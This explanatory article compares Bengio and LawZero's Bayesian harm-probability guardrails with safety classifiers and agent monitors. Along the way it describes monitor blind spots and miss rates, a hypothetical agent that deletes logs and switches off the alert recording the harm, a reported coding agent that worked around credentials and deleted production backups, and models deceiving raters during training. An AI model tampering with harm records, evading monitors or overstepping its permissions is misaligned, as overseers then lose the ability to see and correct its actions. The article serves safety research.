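# Probabilistic world-model guardrails compared with safety classifiers and monitors

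## The safety layers being compared

A guardrail checks what an AI system is about to say or do, and can allow the output, block it or send it back for another attempt. Guardrails matter most for AI agents, which use a language model to run commands, edit files and send messages with little supervision, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has read it. Most safety layers in commercial use today rely on learned judgments about a piece of text or a single action. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, have proposed a guardrail that would instead use a learned model of how the world works to estimate the probability that an action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

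Suppose a company gives an office assistant agent access to its shared drive. An employee tells the agent that the drive is nearly full and asks it to free up space. The agent finds a folder of log files, which programs write automatically to record their activity, and proposes a command that deletes every log older than ninety days. Deleting old logs is usually routine, but it does damage if the folder holds the only copy of records that the company's auditors will want to see.

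### What each layer receives and returns

Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, acts first because it changes the model itself instead of adding a separate check. The model uses only the conversation to decide whether to do the task or decline it, and its reply is the decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked at OpenAI and where it was brittle. OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a fireworks composition from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The paper's replacement, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question. The model's reward during training is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however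 helpful it is. Neither version has much information to use in the log-file case, because the request is ordinary and the conversation contains nothing about whether other copies of the logs exist.

A safety classifier is a separate model that scores text as harmful or acceptable. An input classifier reads the employee's request, and an output classifier reads what the agent produces in response. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an exchange classifier, used at Anthropic, which reads the output together with the request that led to it. This helps when the reply looks harmless without the request, as when a user has told the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavorings. Each classifier returns a score, and the system blocks when the score exceeds a threshold the operator picks. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues based the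 threshold on how many refusals they would tolerate on ordinary traffic, choosing the level at which the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

In the log-file example, the input classifier would return a low score. The output classifier would read a delete command, and its verdict would depend on what its developers had trained it to detect. Anthropic's classifiers in that work cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a low score from them would be correct. Meta's Llama Guard is broader, but *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to erase an entire disk varies with the surrounding text and doesn't account for the action being irreversible. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) similarly criticizes chat classifiers in general for treating safety as a property of text in isolation.

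A monitor watches what an agent does, and sometimes the reasoning it writes beforehand, and flags or stops suspicious steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are commands to other software. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the verdict. It also removes the results that the tools return, because hostile instructions often arrive in them. The monitor then allows or blocks the action. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.

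One of Anthropic's own cases resembles the log-file example. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent issued a command deleting branches on the remote server. The monitor would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. By that standard, it would probably also stop the log deletion, because the user had not given permission. It would not consider whether an archive holds the same logs, and it would not see a directory listing that settled the question, because Anthropic removes tool results from its input. Anthropic has since narrowed this gap for some commands. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor receives the current state of a code repository before any command that could discard uncommitted work.

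Monitors are also part of AI control protocols, which are deployment procedures that aim to stay safe even if the model is working against its overseers. A safety layer can have more than two outcomes. *SAFETY SENTRY* uses three: execute, ask and refuse. For the log files, "ask" is clearly the best, since the employee may know in ten seconds whether the archive is sound.

The damage from a real deletion in 2026 depended on a fact of this kind. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, tried to get around a problem with its credentials and deleted a storage volume, along with the backups stored on it, in a single call. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying afterwards that the written instructions in a system prompt are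 "advisory, not enforcing". A call with the same wording could have done far less damage if the backups had been stored elsewhere.

### Estimating the probability of harm

Bengio's proposed guardrail takes an action, its context and any relevant data, and returns a probability of harm. It then compares that probability with a threshold to decide whether to allow the action. In the version described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system withholds an output if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor compared with abstaining. The comparison matters because abstaining has risks too. In this example, it lets the drive fill up.

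*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies terms from Bayesian statistics to guardrails. A theory is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces the data, including when an action leads to harm. A theory's prior is its probability before the data come in, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. To get the posterior, one multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the data under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

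A simplified case has just two theories about the log files. In the first, a nightly job copies every log to an archive, and deleting the originals does harm only 1% of the time. In the second, the job has broken, the folder holds the only copies, and deletion does harm 60% of the time. Such jobs usually work, so the prior is 90% for the working archive and 10% for the broken one. The newest file in the archive then turns out to be three weeks old. A working archive would look like that 10% of the time, say because of maintenance, and a broken one 90% of the time. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the working archive and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the broken one, so the posterior is 50% for each theory.

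The average harm probability weights each theory's harm probability by its posterior:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \text{data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \text{theory})$$

Before the new fact, the estimated probability of harm was 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 6.9%. Afterwards, it is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 30.5%. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would have allowed the deletion before the new fact and would block it afterwards, even though the command is the same.

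Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the calculation to a committee in which each member holds a different theory and votes on how likely harm is, with more weight for members whose theories fit the data better. If the member who is right is in the minority, the average can come out too low. They therefore propose a cautious bound, the highest harm probability given by any theory that is still plausible, which is 60% in this example. Both the average and the bound assume that one of the theories is true. If none is, perhaps because another department's software reads the old logs every quarter, the set of theories is misspecified, and more data of the same sort may not correct the estimate.

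The real world admits far too many theories to weigh afresh each time an agent wants to delete a file. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. Developers train a neural network on a large collection of inference problems, and the network then returns approximate posteriors almost at once. *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2024) explains that the method is called "amortized" because the computation used in training is spread over all the later quick answers. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, considers this a plausible way to make harm estimates fast enough for use at run time, but lists the trained network's errors among the unsolved problems. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) adds that, to benefit from this speed, the new data should come from the same process as the training problems or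 a closely related one. An agent's most dangerous action may well not meet this condition.

Some guardrails predict consequences without any of these methods, for instance by having a language model describe what a command would do before it runs. The broader term "predictive guardrail" covers both these and the Bayesian kind.

A guardrail that returns probabilities is calibrated if those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the actions it rates at 30% turn out to be harmful. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues include calibration in their definition of an "honest" predictor, but they acknowledge that such a predictor can still be wrong when data are scarce or the prior is bad. Calibration alone also does not prevent harm. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a guardrail that returns 0.01% for every action is perfectly calibrated but stops none of the harmful actions.

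### Miss rates, false blocks and rare harm

Two other numbers measure how well a layer tells harmful actions from harmless ones. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Lowering one tends to raise the other, as the two stages of the Claude Code monitor illustrate. Anthropic tested the fast first filter on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The filter missed 6.6% of the overstepping cases and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecked whatever the filter had flagged, cut the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

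Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged action is actually harmful. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful to begin with. Let 1 action in 10,000 be harmful, and take a layer that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. Per 10,000 actions it raises on average 0.95 correct flags and, from the 9,999 harmless actions, about 100 false ones. That makes about 101 flags, of which about one is right. With base rate $\pi$, miss rate $m$ and false-block rate $f$, the general formula is

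$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

A better catch rate hardly changes the result, because even if a layer missed nothing, only about one in 101 of its flags would be correct. Lowering the false-block rate helps much more. At a rate of 0.1%, roughly one flag in 12 is correct, and at 0.01% nearly half are. Computer security researchers faced the same problem long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small office network with one or two attempted break-ins a day. Even a detector that caught every attempt would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine.

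Test sets can conceal how many false alerts a detector would raise in use, because they contain a much higher share of attacks than a working system would meet. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or otherwise abnormal agent behavior and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. At an attack rate of 2%, one of their own detectors raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, although it ranked an attacked session above an unattacked one about 88% of the time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict misbehavior before it happens, assumes a base rate of 8%. No model it covers caught at least 75% of the misbehavior while getting at least 70% of its flags right.

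How much those false flags matter depends on what happens next. Axelsson expected a human operator who receives mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. In Claude Code, a false block is much less of a problem because the agent usually just has to retry once. For the log files, a miss is worse than a false block because it may lose the records permanently, while a false block leaves some old files on the drive for another day. A calibrated harm probability would at least make that trade-off explicit, since its prior already includes the base rate.

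### Three positions

Bengio argues that harm should be estimated from a world model, case by case and at run time, because a system that has passed every test may still be dangerous in conditions the tests did not cover. Developers who already have agents in use treat tested classifiers and monitors as the workable defense. In one trial, Anthropic's monitor blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while human reviewers blocked only 13.6%. A third position is that the two approaches should be combined. This applies what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls defense in depth, the use of several independent layers so that when one fails, another may still prevent the harm.

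## The Bayesian case: bounding the probability of harm

The average harm probability is the right number to act on if the posterior weights are right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want a stronger assurance, a number at least as high as the true risk whichever theory is true. They prove two bounds of this kind in a paper presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. The developer doesn't have to write a rule defining harm, but does have to supply data that carry information about it. The paper leaves how to produce such data to later work.

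### The most alarming member of the committee

The committee comparison shows why the average can't give that assurance. Suppose a committee has ten members, one of whom has the correct theory, and all ten theories fit the data equally well. Nine members see no danger in an action and the tenth is certain it will do harm. An equal vote puts the risk at 10%, but if the tenth member is right, the real risk is 100%. Since the data don't favor any member, only the highest of the ten estimates is sure not to be too low.

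With enough theories, though, at least one will predict disaster from any action, so the guardrail must exclude theories that the data have made implausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues do this with a cutoff, α, between 0 and 1. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and count a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. At α = 1 only the top theory qualifies, and lowering α lets in more. The cautious bound is the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

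Two actions with the same average risk can have very different cautious bounds. In this example there are only two theories, and α is 0.01:

| | Theory with weight 0.98 | Theory with weight 0.02 | Average harm probability | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Action B | 0% | 100% | 2% | 100% |

A guardrail that uses the average treats the two actions alike. One that uses the cautious bound, with a 10% threshold, allows A and blocks B. The result for B depends heavily on the cutoff α. At α = 0.03, the minority theory no longer counts as plausible, and the bound for B drops from 100% to 0%.

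If the weights are right, the average is correct, and A and B do the same expected harm. A can even look worse over many uses, since a hundred independent uses of A have an 87% chance of doing harm at least once, while a hundred uses of B have a 2% chance of all doing harm and otherwise do none. The cautious bound protects against the weights being wrong, for instance because the data so far happen to have been misleading. It also identifies cases where more information would help. Finding out which theory is true would settle whether B is safe, but would not change the estimated risk of A.

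### Independent data

The first bound applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also requires that the theories can be numbered one by one (there can be infinitely many), that no two make identical predictions, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. A 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior converges on the true theory with probability 1. So after enough observations, the true theory always has more weight than any rival.

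To calculate this bound for a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability under that theory. The theory with the largest product is the cautious theory, and its harm probability is the bound. This method uses no cutoff. For action B above, the products are 0.98 × 0 = 0 and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The minority theory has the larger product, so the bound is 100%.

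The bound holds because, once the true theory has the most weight, a rival can only get a larger product by giving a higher harm probability. The bound therefore equals the true risk if the true theory has the largest product, and exceeds it if a rival does.

Before that point, the bound can be far too low. If the majority theory gave action B a 3% chance of harm instead of zero, its product would be 0.0294, which is larger than the minority theory's 0.02. The bound would then fall from 100% to 3%, even though the minority theory still predicts certain harm. The theorem guarantees that this eventually stops happening if the minority theory is true, but it doesn't give the number of observations needed, so an operator can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet. The independence assumption also fits agents poorly, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Bengio, Cohen and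 colleagues themselves call the assumption unrealistic.

### Data that the agent influences

The second bound drops the independence assumption, so each observation may depend on everything before it, including the agent's own actions. The posterior may then never converge on the true theory, but the true theory is still unlikely to lose much of its weight.

The reason is easiest to see from the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which is large when the posterior is small. In the log file example, suppose the archiving job really has broken. That theory has a prior of 10%, so the inverse starts at 10. A broken archive has a 90% chance of showing a stale newest file, which raises the posterior to 50% and lowers the inverse to 2. It has a 10% chance of showing a recent file, which cuts the posterior to about 1.2% and raises the inverse to 82. The expected value after the check is 0.9 ×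 2 + 0.1 × 82 = 10, the same as before the check. The increases and decreases always balance in this way, because the observations that would lower the true theory's posterior most seldom occur when it is true.

Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. The paper compares it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, an investor could buy it, sell if it reached that price, and profit on average, which contradicts the assumption. Jean Ville's 1939 inequality makes this argument precise. In the archive example, the inverse has at most a 5% chance of ever climbing from 10 to 200, which is the same as the true theory's posterior ever falling from 10% to 0.5%.

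In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If α is less than δ times that prior, the true theory therefore stays in the plausible set throughout, and the most alarming plausible theory must be at least as alarming as the true one. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \text{data}, \text{true theory}) \le \max_{\text{plausible theories}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action}, \text{data}, \text{theory}) \quad \text{if } \alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory})$$

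The bound covers every action at once, so an agent can't escape it by searching for an action the guardrail misjudges, at least when the guardrail computes the posteriors exactly. The paper also gives a version without a plausible set, which divides the largest product of posterior and harm probability by δ times the true theory's prior. That divisor is often so small that the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it useless.

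The result has three limitations for an operator. The failure probability δ applies to the whole history, so in an unlucky run the bound may be too low repeatedly. The bound also covers only one action at a time. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of harm, has about a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. Finally, choosing α requires a lower limit on the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is.

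Like the first result, this one gives no guarantee if the set of theories is misspecified, which is a serious problem for agents in unfamiliar situations.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the bounds on a bandit problem small enough to compute every posterior exactly. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms and receives a random reward. This one has 10 arms, each with a random selection of ten possible features. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features are rewarded, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. An arm's mean reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

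The agent sees the arms' features but not the hidden list. It starts with equal belief in all 1,024 lists, updates after each pull, and tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which the paper counts as a death. The agent therefore seeks the same high rewards that can kill it, which is meant to imitate a conflict between a user's goal, such as profit, and safety. An episode also ends after 25 pulls or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

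The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each guardrail rejects an arm when its estimate of the risk exceeds a threshold. Two use the cautious bounds, one uses the average harm probability, and one uses the true harm probability, which would not be available in practice.

Even the cheating guardrail needed a low threshold to prevent nearly all deaths. At a threshold of 10%, it let the agent die often because small risks add up over 25 pulls. The averaging guardrail had no deaths at low thresholds, but at higher ones deaths were frequent and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail. The plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm when α was close to 0, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected an arm, and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes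 with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on the independent-data bound was about as restrictive as the plausible-set guardrail at low α, even though the bandit violates that bound's assumptions.

The theorem applies only at the restrictive end, where α is small. Every list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 5% failure probability requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If α is above 1/1,024, or roughly 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee.

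Such a small cutoff leads to so many rejections because some lists that predict frequent explosions start out plausible, and the episode is too short to rule out every wrong list. Before the first pull, all 1,024 lists are plausible, including the one in which every feature pays. A typical arm has five features, so its mean reward under that list would be 5. The explosion limit is the mean reward that the best arm has on average, about 4.1, so a typical arm would explode on about four pulls in five under that list. Ruling out a list that is wrong about one feature takes around 20 pulls of arms with that feature. Only about half the arms have it, and the episode ends after 25 pulls.

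A tiny α wouldn't always cause this much difficulty. When theories make clearly different predictions, each observation multiplies the odds against a wrong one, so the data needed grow only with the logarithm of 1/α. If the two archive theories started with equal weight, about six independent checks on the archive would usually reduce the wrong one's weight to below 0.00005. The difficulty persists when theories agree about everything the agent observes and disagree only about harm, because no amount of ordinary data can distinguish them.

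The paper also measured how often the plausible-set bound was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that picked arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. At larger values of α, the bound was high enough much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true explosion risk of 50%, it was usually too low at large values of α. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would matter less.

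So the experiment doesn't show that the cautious bound trades safety against reward better than the average does. But the setup favors the average, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, which made the agent's weights exactly right. The cautious bound is meant for cases where the weights are wrong, and the bandit doesn't include any such cases.

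### When the record of harm is wrong

A guardrail learns about harm from records, and an agent may be able to change those records. Suppose the company learns of damaging deletions only through incident reports. Harm could then be defined as the actual loss of needed files under one theory and as the filing of an incident report under another. While the reporting system works, the two theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the prior ratio.

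Now the agent proposes a command that deletes the logs and switches off the alert that would lead to a report. The first theory predicts harm and the second doesn't. If the second theory started with nine times the weight of the first, the average harm probability is 10%. The cautious bound is 100%, provided α is small enough for both theories to count as plausible.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that, as α approaches 0, the probability that both theories remain in the plausible set until the recording system first fails approaches 1. If the true theory also treats tampering with the records as harm in itself, the guardrail can block the first attempt. It may not be able to block later attempts if the first succeeds, because the records would then show no harm where harm occurred, and the posterior would shift toward the theory that harm is whatever the records show. This is probably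 the best argument for using the cautious bound instead of the average, since the data can't correct the average in this case. But it relies on very small values of α, which led to almost constant rejection in the bandit.

### From a theorem to a working guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list six open problems. The first is how to limit overcaution. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful, and the paper suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help the agent rule them out. Two other problems are how to estimate the posteriors and how to find the cautious theory quickly enough to use at run time. The paper proposes amortized inference for both but warns that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

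The fourth problem is that a complete theory of how the data arose would be too large to handle, since it would have to cover, for example, an office's software, staff and legal duties. The paper favours bounds that would need only partial explanations, like the scenarios a careful person considers before a risky decision. The fifth is how to translate a description of harm in ordinary language into a formal statement that can be given a probability, ideally using several interpretations to reflect the ambiguity of the words. The sixth is that any learned estimator makes errors, which the agent may learn to exploit.

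These problems include most of what a company would need to build the guardrail. A co-author who introduced Bengio and colleagues' work to an AI safety forum agreed with the expected objection that the hard part is getting a Bayesian oracle (a system that can supply the posteriors). The co-author described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" and contrasted it with a formal proof of safety.

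Bengio sees an advantage over other approaches to AI risk in that learned estimates can converge toward the true Bayesian posteriors as computing power increases. The same growth in computing that makes AI systems more dangerous could therefore make the guardrail more accurate. More computing power helps with the computational problems, but it doesn't correct a prior that leaves out the true theory or distinguish between theories that no available data can separate.

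### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The bounds belong to a research program called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio et al., 2024) defines the program by three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the Bayesian guardrail, the theories and their posterior form the world model, the harm variable is the specification, and the comparison of the bound with a threshold serves as the verifier.

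Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures became rare once engineers had a better theory of structures.

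In this program, "guaranteed" covers guarantees of widely varying strength. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets its specification, and a weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a limit that converges as computing power increases, and they list Bengio's work among their central examples. A learned version of his guardrail would be at the weak end of this range because its estimates could be wrong at any particular moment.

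Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but it covered only errors in the program and didn't prove that the landing would succeed. For threats such as engineered viruses or misinformation, Dickson argues, no one can build an accurate enough model or collect the data to run it. He mainly objects to the promise of zero failures, and says that claims about rough estimates of failure rates would be much more reasonable, though much less interesting. Bengio's bound allows for some probability of harm, so it doesn't make that promise. Dickson's objection about models still applies, because the theorem assumes that one of the theories describes the world correctly.

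In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that a world model and a verifier don't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, defended the program in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as its errors are on the safe side. For instance, it might be possible to establish that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, the same kind of overcaution seen in the bandit experiment.

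Ammann also limits the program to areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and says it is a poor fit for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. An office agent seems closer to a chatbot than to a power grid, because it takes instructions in English and works on files whose value depends on what people intend to do with them. One commenter on her post, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it matters. The commenter called the program "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old.

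Part of Ammann's defense doesn't apply to Bengio's version. Hatfield-Dodds argued that the weights of large neural networks are too complicated to verify. Ammann answered that the guarantees concern a formal world model that people can inspect and that contains at most some small networks. A guardrail based on amortized inference would keep its approximate posterior inside a trained network, possibly a large one, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection would apply to it.

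*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum note, accepts the mathematics of the Bayesian bounds but argues that their key condition, that the true theory is among the candidates, is circular. Knowing that the condition holds would require checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

The charge of circularity goes a little too far, because a developer can make the condition, and therefore the guarantee, more believable without knowing the truth. The developer can do this by including a very broad range of theories, such as every theory that a computer program can express. But each theory's prior then becomes tiny. With 100 yes-or-no features instead of 10, a uniform prior would give each list a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. A broader set also includes more theories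 that predict harm, which the data must rule out before the guardrail can allow many actions.

Recent work has clarified what formal guarantees can cover. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no set of rules with mechanically checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem about prime numbers, and do something forbidden if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. This is a worst-case result, so a gatekeeper can still certify many programs. It also doesn't rule out Bengio's approach, which estimates the probability of harm rather than trying to prove that harm will never happen. *Containment Verification* (2026) obtains a formal guarantee for an agent's external actions,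 provided they all pass through a verified interface. The guarantee doesn't cover deception or manipulation, because detecting them requires interpreting the meaning of the AI's output.

The program's main public test was Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched under David Dalrymple. Its original aim, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team for the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities the team would have developed would probably arrive anyway. He had also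 thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the call for a general-purpose workflow as cancelled. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Ammann now directs the program. Her updated thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million to tools for mathematical modeling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. It also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The program is due to end in late 2027.

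The change is weak evidence about whether the Bayesian bounds can work, since ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. But it means this program probably won't produce the general-purpose demonstration that critics requested. Ammann's thesis still includes limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues use a similar comparison in LawZero's 2026 design for an honest harm predictor.

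## LawZero's design for an honest harm predictor

The 2024 bounds take the posterior as given. In practice, a trained network would have to supply it, and the network could be inaccurate. If training has also instilled goals in the network, its harm estimates might be too low exactly where a low estimate would serve those goals. Scientist AI, the system LawZero plans to build, is meant to prevent this. Bengio and twelve co-authors presented the idea in 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues formalized it in mid-2026.

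In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces unwanted goals to the two stages of ordinary training. Language models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, including flattering or deceiving the people who rate it. In CBS News' interview *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio compared current practice to rewarding drivers for arriving early while placing speed detectors along the highway, so that drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there.

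Scientist AI would have no such reward. In the non-technical overview *by not desiring*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting goals and the means to act.

### Separating claims from facts

The first step is to rewrite the training data as statements that are either true or false, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems stay as plain facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record of what was said, with its source and date. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be true or false. A Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth accelerates upward becomes a record that the society made that claim in 2025.

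In the log-file example, a directory listing that shows a three-week-old archive would go in as a fact. A colleague's message that the archive is fine would go in as "a colleague wrote on Monday that the archive is fine". The network would then have to use the listing, the message and the rest of the data to estimate the probability that the archive really is fine.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* links this step to Anthropic's finding that training on text about bad behavior makes models more likely to behave that way. LawZero argues that if deception appears in the data only as something a particular person did, training gives the network no incentive to imitate it.

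Plain facts are scarce outside science and mathematics, so the network might come to treat "X is true" as meaning "people say X". To counter this, the design includes the truth of X among the possible explanations whenever someone claims X. If many unconnected sources agree, the truth of their claim is usually a simpler explanation than a separate reason for each source. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption that still needs testing, for instance by asking the same question in both forms and in several translations. The assumption matters a good deal for a harm predictor because most records of harm, such as complaints and incident reports, are themselves claims.

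The 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualization but no algorithm. It also rules out the shortcut of starting from an existing language model, because that model would already have learned from text that mixes claims with facts.

### From a question to a harm estimate

Two trained components produce the estimate. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior. The Explainer proposes further statements that would help settle the question, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to those too. The Predictor can give a quick answer alone. When a slower answer is acceptable, the system samples several sets of explanatory statements, works out the answer under each and averages the results. This is a form of amortized inference.

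In the log deletion example, the Explainer might propose the statement "the nightly archiving job still works". The system would average the harm probabilities for a working and a broken job, as in the earlier two-theory calculation. It can also return the statement as an explanation, and the employee could then check the job.

The 2026 design estimates an average harm probability rather than the cautious bound. For caution, it relies on conservative thresholds and abstains when uncertainty is large.

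Bengio and colleagues prove a result about overconfidence, which here means that the Predictor gives a harm a probability below 1% when the exact posterior probability is above 2%. If the Predictor converges on the posterior for the questions that arise in use, the share of those questions on which it is overconfident approaches zero as training continues. This convergence is an assumption, and even if it holds, the Predictor can still be overconfident on questions that rarely arise.

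### The blocking rule

Ordinary code around the Predictor, which the paper calls a scaffold, decides what leaves the system. Before releasing an output, it gets two harm probabilities from the Predictor, $p_r$ if it releases the output and $p_w$ if it withholds it. It withholds the output if

$$\ln\frac{p_r}{1-p_r} - \ln\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} \ge \text{release threshold}$$

Each term on the left is a log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. The release threshold is written as α in the paper, but it is unrelated to the plausibility cutoff α in the 2024 bound.

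Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the scaffold withholds an output and 1% if it releases it. The log-odds are about −6.9 and −4.6, so releasing the output raises them by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, which means the odds rise roughly tenfold. The scaffold would withhold this output if the release threshold were 2 and release it if the threshold were 3.

Log-odds make the rule sensitive to small risks. Going from one in a million to one in 100,000 also adds 2.3 to the log-odds, which is sensible if the harm is a catastrophe. But the rule allows large increases in probability when the risk is already high. With a release threshold of 2, an output could raise the probability of harm from 30% to 75% and still be released.

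That leniency matters most when doing nothing is dangerous, such as when a full drive is about to stop the company's billing system. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice. They say other cases need a separate analysis and that an agent would need a safe default action. An operator could also add a plain upper limit on the probability of harm after release.

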